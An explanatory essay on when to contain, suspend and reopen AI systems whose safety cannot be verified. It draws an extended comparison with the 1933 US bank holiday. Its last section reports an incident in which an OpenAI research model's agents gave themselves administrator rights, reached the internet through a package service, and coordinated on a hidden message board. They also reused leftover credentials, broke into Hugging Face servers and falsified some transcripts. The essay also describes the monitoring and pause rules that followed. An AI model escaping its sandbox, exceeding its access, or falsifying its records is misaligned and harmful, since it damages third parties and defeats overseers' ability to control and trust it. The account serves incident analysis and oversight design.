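# Restoring trust in AI systems whose soundness cannot yet be verified

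## What has to be decided when an AI system cannot be verified

Advanced AI systems sometimes cause alarm before anyone can establish whether they are safe. A system may have broken into a computer, or a researcher may have found a way around its safeguards. By then, hospitals, banks and software firms may depend on it. Its developer, its customers and public authorities must then decide what to stop, for how long, and on what terms to restart it. They usually have to decide without knowing whether the system is safe, because no current inspection can establish how it will behave.

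Several such decisions were made in 2026. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched off its two most advanced models for every customer. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could not otherwise comply with a government order. In August, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

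In a hypothetical case, a hospital has used an AI system for a year to order medicines and book operating theatres, and the system has done both well. The developer then announces that the same model, at a freight company in another country, used a password nobody had given it to get into a server full of customer records. Nobody knows why. The hospital's system has done nothing of the kind, but the hospital now has to decide whether to switch it off.

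### Learned behaviour and shared weights

The model in this story is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Lawmakers have sometimes tried to define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training, with 10^26 operations as a common threshold. That threshold no longer identifies frontier models well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations, and many with far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese news site IT之家.

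An ordinary stock-control program contains instructions that an engineer wrote, such as to order a hundred more boxes when fewer than forty remain. An inspector can read that line and know what the program will do. A frontier model has no such line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that it consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, known as its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The result is an enormous list of numbers, and any rule about ordering medicines is spread across it in a form that nobody can read directly. The developer is not much better placed than the inspector. Anthropic conceded in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most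 of the things they do.

A model's weights are stored in a file, and whoever holds that file can run copies on as many machines as they can pay for without retraining the model. Every copy starts with identical weights. As an indication of scale, Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes more than 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, largely on their own) working at once on Anthropic's internal platform, though not necessarily all on one model. Monitoring software blocked only about one in 47,000 of their decisions, but the company had analysed over a billion decisions, so more than 21,000 actions were blocked.

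Copies of a model may also share its weaknesses, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents working on the same mission both failed. When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%. In some arrangements one agent handed its work to the other, so the first agent's mistakes could have caused the second to fail, but the pattern also appeared where neither agent saw the other's output. Agents on models from different companies tended to fail together too, which suggests that some missions were hard for any model.

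So the freight company's trouble is evidence about the hospital's system, and the hospital's clean year is less reassuring than it looks. It still offers some reassurance, because a model is only one part of a working system, and the hospital's version has its own instructions, filters and permissions. A copy that can reach only the pharmacy and the operating theatre schedule cannot do what a copy with access to a file server did.

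### Soundness, verification and the ways of stopping

The hospital wants to know whether its system is sound, meaning that it will behave acceptably in the conditions it will meet. Verification means establishing soundness well enough to rely on it, by proof, inspection or sufficient testing. A system can easily be sound without being verified, because soundness does not depend on what anyone knows about the system. In mature safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical threshold of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust figures for the chance that an AI system will avoid a particular harm. Testing provides less assurance than a buyer would hope, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

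Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, are less troubled by this than most. They observe that people are black boxes too. We judge colleagues without inspecting their neurons, by asking for reasons, checking whether today's answer fits yesterday's, and probing the weak points. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems in the same way for as long as they use them. The hospital would do well to adopt this habit. It does not amount to verification, as they concede, because a capable enough system could pass every such check and still be unreliable in ways that matter.

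While the question stays open, the hospital and the developer can still take practical steps. *Containment* means immediately limiting what a system can reach or affect while the cause of a problem is unknown. The hospital might cut the system's internet connection and have a pharmacist approve each order. *Suspension* temporarily stops a system's training, testing or use. *Reopening* lets a suspended system run again, fully or in stages, perhaps with theatre bookings first and medicines a month later. A *guarantee* is a promise, from a party able to pay, to cover losses above a stated amount. If the developer promises to cover everything beyond £1 million, that limits the hospital's financial loss, but it gives no evidence that the system is sound and cannot undo an injury to a patient.

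### Trust and good reason for trust

These measures don't settle whether the hospital's staff should trust the system. The philosopher Onora O'Neill discussed the general problem in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," she argued, using "guarantees" to mean certainties rather than promises to pay. People need trust when they lack certainty, so they will sometimes misplace it, and the useful question is how to place it well.

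*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Users trust a system when they accept being vulnerable to what it does, and the system is trustworthy if it can keep to a particular undertaking, which the paper calls a contract. Staff may reasonably trust the hospital's system to order antibiotics but not trust it with passwords. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If the model gets worse, trust based on pharmacists' weekly checks of a sample of orders should fall, while trust based on clear screens and a familiar supplier will stay the same. Under this definition, a person can trust a sound system for bad reasons and never be harmed by doing so.

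Trust is hard to measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers commonly count how often people follow a system's advice, which doesn't separate trust from reliance. O'Neill had already pointed out that continued use is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative, and that what they tell pollsters is not much better. If a hospital keeps its AI system because staff no longer know how to manage without one, that doesn't show that they trust it.

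Making an AI system sound is not enough to make people trust it appropriately. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a perfectly safe system that nobody understands leads people to accept it blindly or reject it entirely. Even so, O'Neill thinks it is a mistake to work directly on the public's attitude. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the task of rebuilding trust misconceived. She told an interviewer for the Holberg Prize in *What ought we do?* that trustworthiness matters more than trust, which is a response to it.

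### The two errors and who pays for them

Whoever decides whether to keep using an unverified AI system might mistakenly keep an unsound one running or stop a sound one. These errors often come from trusting the system more or less than it warrants. Jacovi and colleagues, using terms from research on automation, say that too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse.

If the hospital keeps an unsound system running, patients may get the wrong medicine. The freight company's customers, whose records leaked, had probably never heard of the model. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which many of the harms fall on third parties and companies have too little reason to prevent them. If the hospital stops a sound system, the developer loses revenue and the staff go back to telephones and spreadsheets, but patients are harmed too, because their operations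 are postponed. Anthropic, objecting to the order of June 2026, stressed that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the loss to those people was still real. Such losses are easy to overlook because postponed operations seldom make the news the way leaked databases do.

Whether to stop an unverified AI system for a day depends on the probability *p* that it is unsound, the harm *H* an unsound system would do in that day, and the cost *C* of a day without it. Stopping is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*. If a day without the system costs £50,000 and an unsound one would do £5 million of harm, the system should stop whenever *p* is above 1%. For a developer that would bear the whole £50,000 but pay for only a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 10%, so when *p* is between 1% and 10% the developer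 has a financial reason to keep running a system that should stop.

Nobody knows *p*, but *H* is partly a matter of choice. If a pharmacist's approval of each order brings the possible harm down to £1 million a day, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. This is the case for containment and for limits on what a system may do. The calculation is crude because it gives no extra weight to irreversible harms and ignores the value of stopping the system to allow time for investigation. Taking that time also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which authorities that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed.

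### Who decides, and what each can see

The developer knows the most about a model, including what data went into training, what safety problems turned up and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company. The developer can halt training, stop using the model internally and cut off customers who reach it over the internet, but it cannot recall weights that it has published for anyone to download.

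Outsiders depend on what the developer shows them. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data over about eleven weeks, but METR had no power to stop anything. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's development was accelerating. Anthropic's redactions limited how much of its detailed estimates METR could publish, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report carried by Boston 25 News.

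A customer such as the hospital is in nearly the opposite position. It sees its own logs and near misses but nothing of the training. It can act at once, because it needs nobody's permission to remove the system's access to the pharmacy, or to go back to an older model if it has kept one ready.

The law determines what a regulator can see and stop. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request information from providers of the most advanced models, request access to a model for evaluation and require measures against a risk. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out. The Office prefers to start with talks, and the Commission can make commitments that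 a provider offers in them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

An insurer can refuse to pay for harm caused by an AI system, and a hospital without cover may then decide to stop using the system, though the insurer cannot switch it off itself. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that standard policy wording in force since January 2026 lets American insurers exclude injury and damage resulting from generative AI output. Insurers have trouble quantifying the risk, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. Tom's Hardware reports that Mosaic, a specialist insurer, declined to cover large language models, calling their output "a black box". Insurers worry more that a single model could trigger many claims at once, because many deployments share the same weights.

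### The order of the decisions

The decisions come in a rough order, based mostly on how long each can wait. The hospital and the developer begin with containment because it cannot wait for an explanation. Next, somebody has to work out what they can learn from tests and logs in the days available, and what will remain uncertain. That affects whether to suspend every system built on the model, at the hospital and the freight company alike, or to judge each on its own evidence. Suspending systems beyond one company's own requires legal authority, so somebody must also decide who may give the order and what reasons they owe to those affected.

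Even then, the system may well still be unverified. A guarantee or a limit on what the system may do can cap the loss if running it turns out to be a mistake. The parties can then settle the conditions for reopening. Public confidence tends to return last, if at all, and somebody still has to check that the system deserves it. In practice the stages overlap. For example, OpenAI restarted some of its research work in 2026 while other parts stayed on hold.

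American officials made most of these decisions within about ten days in March 1933, for thousands of banks whose books nobody could examine in time.

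## How American banks were closed and reopened in 1933

American banks were in trouble long before March 1933. Awalt (1969), in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, counted 2,290 failures in 1931 alone. Francis Awalt was acting Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised national banks (those with a federal charter), and he was largely responsible for deciding which of them could reopen. Banks lend out most of what their customers deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. It can fail in a *run*, when people rush to withdraw because others are withdrawing or might. Depositors in 1933 had no federal insurance, and they had no good way to tell a sound bank from a weak one because the Depression had reduced the value of most of what banks owned.

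### Michigan closes its banks

The crisis became acute in Detroit, where the Union Guardian Trust Company was running out of money. Officials planned a rescue based on a loan from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to banks. The plan depended on Henry Ford, the company's largest depositor, agreeing to let other creditors be repaid before $7.5 million of his deposits. On 13 February two of President Hoover's officials went to Ford's office to ask him, and he refused. He added that if the trust company did not open the next morning, he would also withdraw his deposits from the First National Bank of Detroit, which Awalt put at $25 million. Awalt would not let one man get his money out ahead of everyone else, so he told his colleagues that he would keep the city's two big national banks shut. At about one in the morning on 14 February, Governor William Comstock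 declared an eight-day holiday for Michigan's banks, which the state later extended.

Awalt had opposed a state holiday because he was sure it would spread. He reasoned that banks in the panic of 1907 had been short of cash and had coped by settling debts among themselves with certificates. In 1933 people doubted whether the banks' assets were any good, and certificates could not resolve that doubt.

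In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009), Silber argues that Comstock started the panic he was trying to prevent, because depositors elsewhere took the closure as proof that banks were unsafe. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly ruled out bank holidays in their states. On 24 February, Maryland's governor announced a bank holiday for the next day, though he said he saw no justification for the recent withdrawals. By 4 March, banks had closed in 28 states and some or most had closed in another 10, according to an Associated Press count that included the District of Columbia. Banks in the remaining 11 were limiting withdrawals, often to 5% of a deposit.

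Currency in circulation rises when people turn their deposits into cash and keep it at home. Silber gives the weekly figures:

| Week ending (1933) | Currency in circulation ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 |
| 15 February | 5.56 |
| 22 February | 5.70 |
| 1 March | 6.43 |
| 8 March | 7.25 |
| 15 March | 6.98 |
| 22 March | 6.32 |
| 29 March | 6.07 |
| 7 June | 5.48 |

People withdrew $1.78 billion between 8 February and 8 March, $1.55 billion of it after 22 February, more than a week after Michigan closed its banks. By then other states were closing theirs too. Michigan's closure probably set off the panic, but it is hard to blame all of it on Michigan's governor.

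There was also a rush for gold. Anyone with dollars could exchange them for gold at $20.67 an ounce, and many investors expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar. The gold reserves of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the central banking system's twelve regional banks, fell from $965 million on 1 February to $381 million on 4 March, according to daily records used in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (Wigmore, 1987). The Chicago Reserve Bank refused to help the New York bank. During the night before Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March, officials in Washington worked to persuade the governors of New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and other large states to close their banks.

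### The national holiday and the sorting of the banks

At one in the morning on Monday 6 March, Roosevelt ordered a halt to all banking transactions, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. He relied on a wartime law of 1917 that Hoover's attorney general had thought a weak basis for such an order, and Congress confirmed the order three days later. Officials quickly made exceptions so that food could still move around the country. The order replaced a confusing mix of state restrictions with one national rule, and because every bank was now closed, no single closed bank stood out.

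Treasury officials had started planning the reopening two days earlier. They sorted banks into three classes. Class A banks had enough cash and easily sold assets to meet every demand, Class B banks needed support, and Class C banks would stay shut or reopen only after reorganisation. In the early hours of 8 March Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked each to send a sorted list of his banks by six that evening. A lawyer then spent the night sticking coloured pins in a map to check that every part of the country would have a bank.

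Officials could not have inspected thousands of banks in that time, so examiners worked from recent reports already on file, according to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023). The reports on the 5,938 national banks were fairly good because examiners usually visited twice a year, though much had changed since the last visits. Federal officials knew much less about the state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and left state officials to judge them. Awalt and many of his colleagues thought this was a mistake but saw no alternative.

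The Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on 9 March, let many more banks open. It allowed the Reserve Banks to issue new currency against a much wider range of bank assets, so a bank with sound but slow-moving loans could borrow cash to pay its depositors. It also allowed the RFC to buy shares in weak banks and the Comptroller to put a conservator in charge of a bank with impaired assets. Awalt, the only witness before the Senate committee, said that about 2,600 national banks could open without the law and 5,300 with it. The additional 2,700 could open because they now had a lender, though examiners had learned nothing new about them.

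For that to work, the Reserve Banks had to lend freely, and some of their heads were cautious. The Treasury therefore insisted that each member bank get its district Reserve Bank's approval before reopening. Awalt and the Treasury Secretary, William Woodin, reasoned that a Reserve Bank that had approved a bank would have to support it afterwards. The Federal Reserve Board objected strongly. One of the hardest cases was the Bank of America in California, which owed depositors more than $600 million. An examiner had written in 1932 that the economy and the bank's management would put it in jeopardy, although a newer report did not show it to be insolvent. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank refused to approve it for about eight hours, then gave in at two in the morning Washington time. On 11 March Roosevelt privately promised the Reserve Banks that he would ask Congress to cover any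 losses on these loans.

The same day, Roosevelt read a draft of his radio talk to Woodin, Awalt and a member of the Federal Reserve Board. Awalt said it was a fine speech but warned that, in the hurry, some of the banks they opened might not be sound. Roosevelt snapped at him and repeated that they would "open only sound banks". On the evening of Sunday 12 March he spoke to the country for fifteen minutes. He explained in plain words how the reopening would work and said that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. He added that a bank opening on a later day had exactly the same status as one that opened the next morning.

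### What happened when they reopened

Licensed banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities opened on 13 March, those in about 250 other cities with clearing houses on the 14th, and the rest from the 15th. People queued to deposit money. By 29 March they had brought back $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the $1.78 billion they had withdrawn, and by early June currency in circulation was back to its February level.

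Jaremski and colleagues count 16,790 commercial banks in business on 6 March, leaving out private and mutual savings banks. By the end of the month 11,793 of these had fully reopened, about 85% of them within the first week, and another 1,685 had reopened under restrictions. In Massachusetts, customers of restricted banks could at first withdraw only $10, for food, fuel and medicine. The paper gives both 1,500 and 3,000 as the number of banks that reopened over the next three months. Just under 4,000 banks closed for good or needed substantial new capital before they could reopen.

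The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, and the Dow Jones index closed 15.34% above its level of 3 March, a record one-day rise. Silber asks how surprising that was, since the market had eight trading days' worth of news to absorb. Prices had lately varied by about 2.48% a day, which over eight days comes to 2.48% × √8, or roughly 7%. The rise was about twice that, which makes it narrowly statistically significant by the usual test. Newspapers at the time attributed the rise to the bank reopening, but the Chicago Tribune also credited a bill to cut federal salaries and veterans' benefits.

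Some of the calm was compulsory, because Treasury rules forbade banks to pay out money they believed a customer meant to hoard. Private dealing in gold was also now illegal. *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2021) cites newspaper headlines from that week warning that the authorities would identify gold hoarders and reporting that frightened hoarders were handing money in. The return of several hundred million dollars in gold is therefore weak evidence of confidence. The return of ordinary banknotes is better evidence, because people could more easily have kept those at home.

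### Why depositors came back

Silber argues that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in a licensed bank. The Reserve Banks could supply a licensed bank with as much currency as it needed, and Roosevelt's private promise to cover their losses removed their main reason to hold back. On 13 March the New York Times reported that some bankers took the Act as a guarantee of deposits, "not officially but morally". Directors of the New York Reserve Bank had used similar words in their minutes a few days before. Silber concedes that most Americans did not read the Times and that the public did not know about Roosevelt's promise. He suggests, following one of Roosevelt's advisers, that the administration set out to convince business leaders and bankers first, and the public through them. This is plausible, but he has no direct evidence of what ordinary depositors believed. Banks seemed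 likely to need little of the new currency, but that could be expected whether depositors believed in a guarantee or had calmed down for some other reason.

Wigmore objects that federal deposit insurance began only in 1934 and covered just $2,500 per depositor, so it did little for the large accounts that held about two-thirds of the money. This is a reason not to credit the formal insurance scheme, but it doesn't weaken Silber's argument, which concerns an unwritten, unlimited guarantee made nine months earlier.

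Conti-Brown and Vanatta give more of the credit to the bank examiners. In their view, supervisors had known for years which banks were in trouble but could not close them. Roosevelt gave them that power, and because they kept some banks shut, people could believe him when he said that the others were sound. The choice of which banks to reopen did reflect their finances. Jaremski and colleagues found that banks with more cash, capital and assets were more likely to reopen in March. Few banks failed after the holiday. Wigmore counts 154 closures in the rest of 1933, about a sixth of the yearly rate from 1930 to 1932.

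The supervisors themselves thought less of their work. Officers of the New York Reserve Bank complained that the task was impossible, and Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, later wrote that a great many unsound banks had reopened. Some closed again within weeks. Generous lending that kept weak banks open could also explain the low failure rate, so the rate alone does not show that the examiners chose well. Their review perhaps mattered most because the public could see it. Depositors knew that officials had turned thousands of banks away, even if they could not tell whether these were the right ones.

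Wigmore instead emphasizes gold and foreign exchange. He points out that New York's big banks held $5.7 billion in highly liquid assets, against $5.8 billion in deposits and borrowings that they might have to repay at once. The New York Reserve Bank could still have issued $9 billion in currency and was short only of gold. Roosevelt stopped the gold drain by immediately banning private gold dealing and restricting foreign exchange. Between April and July he let the price of gold rise to about $35 an ounce, after which there was little left to gain by betting against the dollar.

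This account convincingly explains why New York closed when it did and why the gold stopped leaving, but it explains the return of the banknotes less well. The rules on gold did not oblige anybody to deposit the paper money they had been keeping, yet two-thirds of the cash had come back before the dollar began to fall in April. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue for the opposite sequence, in which the repaired banking system made the devaluation possible.

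Many people at the time credited President Roosevelt. Two compared the holiday to a slap in the face for someone in hysterics, and others praised his calm and clarity on the radio. Wigmore doubts that this explains much, because many large depositors had little faith in Roosevelt and kept their money in the banks anyway. Earlier reassurances had also failed to stop withdrawals, including Hoover's praise for the strength of the banking system and the governor of Maryland's statement that depositors had no reason to withdraw. Roosevelt's talk differed mainly because it was backed by a law, a lender and a list of banks. But the historian Frederick Lewis Allen, whom Silber quotes, thought people might have panicked again if they had realised that nobody could separate sound banks from unsound ones in a few days.

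One event cannot show how much each measure contributed, since all of them except the devaluation came within about ten days. But Awalt's account suggests that the guarantee and the review belong together. A licence both recorded an examiner's judgement and committed a Reserve Bank to lend, as the Treasury wanted.

### How depositors read the reopening dates

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from newspapers, memoirs and national totals, but Jaremski and colleagues used data on individual banks. They combined balance sheets for 1932 and 1933 from a bankers' directory, reopening dates from the Federal Reserve's internal weekly lists, and national banks' yearly accounts for 1928 to 1940. This let them compare banks that had fully reopened by 29 March with banks that fully reopened between April and July.

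The reopening date was a noisy signal of a bank's health. The researchers' statistical models used balance sheets and local conditions to predict whether a bank had reopened in March, and were right about 76% of the time. Answering "yes" for every bank would have been right 69% of the time. Officials had guessed at the value of assets, wanted a working bank in every community, and may have let politics sway them. But some of the apparent noise came from officials knowing things that the researchers didn't. All the models predicted an early reopening for the Harriman National Bank in New York, which looked large and full of cash. Officials kept it shut, and its president was convicted of bank fraud in 1934.

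Roosevelt had told people to ignore the date on which a bank reopened, but they paid attention to it. By July, a bank that had reopened in March had 15% more assets than one that reopened later. Among national banks, those that reopened early had been 6.6% larger than the others in 1932 and were 39.6% larger by the end of 1933. Even the late banks with the strongest published figures fared worse in deposits than the early banks with the weakest. Jaremski and colleagues concluded that the stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade, although some of these banks had reopened only days or weeks after their rivals.

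The public believed Roosevelt's assurance that reopened banks were safe, but not that they were equally safe, which weakens the case that his persuasiveness caused the recovery. Jaremski and colleagues think it also counts against the government guarantee as an explanation. If people had returned because the government stood behind every licensed bank, they would have had no reason to prefer one to another, and the gap should have closed quickly. This argument has some force, but it concerns only how licensed banks fared against each other. A guarantee could still explain why money came back at all, while the reopening dates could explain which banks received it. The gap may also have lasted because customers who changed banks in March never bothered to change back.

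Among the banks that reopened early, capital made little difference to how well a bank kept its deposits. Depositors trusted the licence more than the bank. That was reasonable because a Reserve Bank backed the licence, but it would not have protected them if that backing had not been real.

Deposits moved between counties as well as between banks. In a county where the share of banks reopening in March was ten percentage points higher, deposits were about 6.1% higher in 1933 and still 1.8% higher in 1941. Yet Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable effect on how fast counties recovered in retail sales, wholesale trade, manufacturing or the number of people filing tax returns. They infer that governments can treat strong and weak banks differently in a crisis without slowing the recovery. But conditions were favourable because, as they note, federal agencies were by then lending to firms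 that local banks turned away. Their comparison of counties also could not detect any effect that the whole country shared.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

None of these historians was writing about AI, so any lesson for it is an argument by analogy, though part of the analogy holds up well. Awalt could sort the national banks in days because examiners had been visiting them for years, but he could do little with the state banks, whose records he lacked. A regulator that starts gathering evidence about a model only after an alarm is raised will be no better placed than he was with the state banks. Michigan's experience suggests that people treat a partial suspension as a warning in itself. If one country switches off a model, customers elsewhere may well assume that its officials know of a problem. Customers are also likely to treat the order in which systems come back as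 a ranking of their soundness, whatever the developer tells them, and that impression may last.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to runs. A bank's soundness depends partly on what its depositors believe, because it can fail if too many of them withdraw their money. Roosevelt's assurance that the reopened banks were sound could therefore help make them sound. If every customer of the hospital's AI system left tomorrow, the model's weights would not change, and it would be no more likely to use a stolen password. Losing customers could eventually hurt safety if the developer cut its safety staff to save money, but that effect is slower and less certain. Winning customers back likewise does not make an unsound model sound, and it exposes more people to the model.

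The losses differ too. A depositor can lose a known sum of money from a bank they chose, and a government can repay it. Bank failures also hurt people who had no account, as officials warned Ford when they pleaded with him, but much of the damage was still financial. The freight company's customers had not chosen the model that exposed their records, and nobody can make those records secret again. The 1933 promise to lend also made the banks themselves safer, because it removed the reason to run. A developer's promise to pay for damage may motivate the developer to be careful, but it does not change the model.

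Finally, each of the 16,790 banks had its own books. Falling prices hurt them all, and fear spread from one to the next, but a bad loan at a bank in Detroit did not mean that a bank in Baltimore held the same loan. Officials could therefore open most banks and hold the others back. If the freight company's system took the password because of something in its weights, the hospital's copy has the same fault, and sorting customers into strong and weak would not find a copy without it. Officials could still distinguish between the two systems by what each can access. They would also have one advantage over Awalt, since they could learn something about every copy from a single good investigation of the model. If they found a serious fault, however, they might have no sound copy to reopen first.

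## Containing a system before the cause is known

On the morning after the developer's announcement, the hospital in the hypothetical case knows only that a copy of its model running somewhere else took a password. Finding the cause may take weeks, but the first containment steps do not depend on it and are much the same for the hospital and the developer. OpenAI had to take these steps in July 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that happened and which warnings the company missed.

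### The first steps

Stopping or restricting the activity comes first, because harm can continue during the other steps. A developer can usually stop an experiment outright, but a hospital with patients waiting may prefer to restrict what the system can do.

Somebody then has to save the logs, which record what the system did, and the exact weights it was running on, because a retrained model may behave differently. Investigators will need both, and repairs can easily destroy them. When OpenAI took a compromised server offline that July, it kept the contents of the storage, and it later moved the weights of the model mainly responsible into restricted storage. The logs should also be kept where the system cannot reach them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) evaluated transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that agents had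 falsified parts of about 7% of them, though OpenAI reports that the logs its own monitors read were unaffected.

A system's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems, remain dangerous after it has stopped because they work for whoever finds a copy. On 19 July, agents running one OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

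People who may be affected need a warning early enough to protect themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity before the company knew whose agents had attacked it or whether they had reached customer data. OpenAI was slower in another case. One of its agents got into an Australian health-services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

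Everyone also needs to know, preferably before an alarm, who may stop a run and who may restart it. An engineer on call at night should be able to stop an experiment, because colleagues can undo a needless stop in the morning. Restarting exposes people to the same harm, so that decision can wait for someone who has seen evidence about the cause. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. After the July incident, the company began writing clearer rules on both stopping and restarting.

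### The warnings OpenAI missed

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training a research model that it never intended to release. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to let them reach the internet or one another. They could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog storage service that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

Some of the agents' tasks were impossible as set. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and these grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way through Artifactory to the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access at about that time, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant either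 was.

A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Responders correctly traced it to agents that were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and using the message board to move around the network. They left the test running, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports. ExploitGym requires agents to break into software, so the staff may have expected some aggressive activity, but they apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

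Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident and found that someone or something had taken over the service. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. They blocked the weakness the agents had used, reported it to JFrog, and stopped giving new research jobs a shared password. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

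The repair seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, according to the log in OpenAI's technical report. Agents got through by another route just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents taking part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

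On 19 July, OpenAI staff traced an alert about unusual activity on the company's own systems to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, so the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on 21 July.

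### Why the repair did not last

OpenAI's researchers explained at a security conference in August that the company had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. Staff had closed a weakness in Artifactory, but the repair did not change the agents' tendency to search for weaknesses whenever they could not complete a task.

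OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the research model. During the run, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and shared data with each other without permission. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Wiping the message board deleted the notes, but any habits the model had acquired were still in its weights.

OpenAI restarted the same test, ExploitGym, with much the same agents, and they found another way out. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. Agents that were allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the discussion, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the unsolved tasks and how much to the extra time.

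The staff had reasons to think they had done enough. They were dealing with an outage and a break-in, and the normal response to a break-in is to close the security hole and change the passwords. This usually works because the intruder is outside and stays there, but at OpenAI the intruders were the agents the company was about to restart. Before restarting them, staff could have asked how the repair would change what an agent did the next time it faced an impossible task. The freight company would make a similar mistake if it changed the stolen password and declared the matter closed.

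### The 30-minute rule

By 27 June OpenAI had a genuine alert and a largely correct diagnosis, but no rule that required anyone to stop the test. It adopted one in August, around the time it disclosed its two-week training pause. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of identifying concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same procedure.

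Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop. The alert of 27 June was true, so nobody could have shown it to be false. If the alert had counted as serious enough, the rule would have required the test to stop two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

The monitoring covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, when they use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). For the more powerful Astra models, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot.

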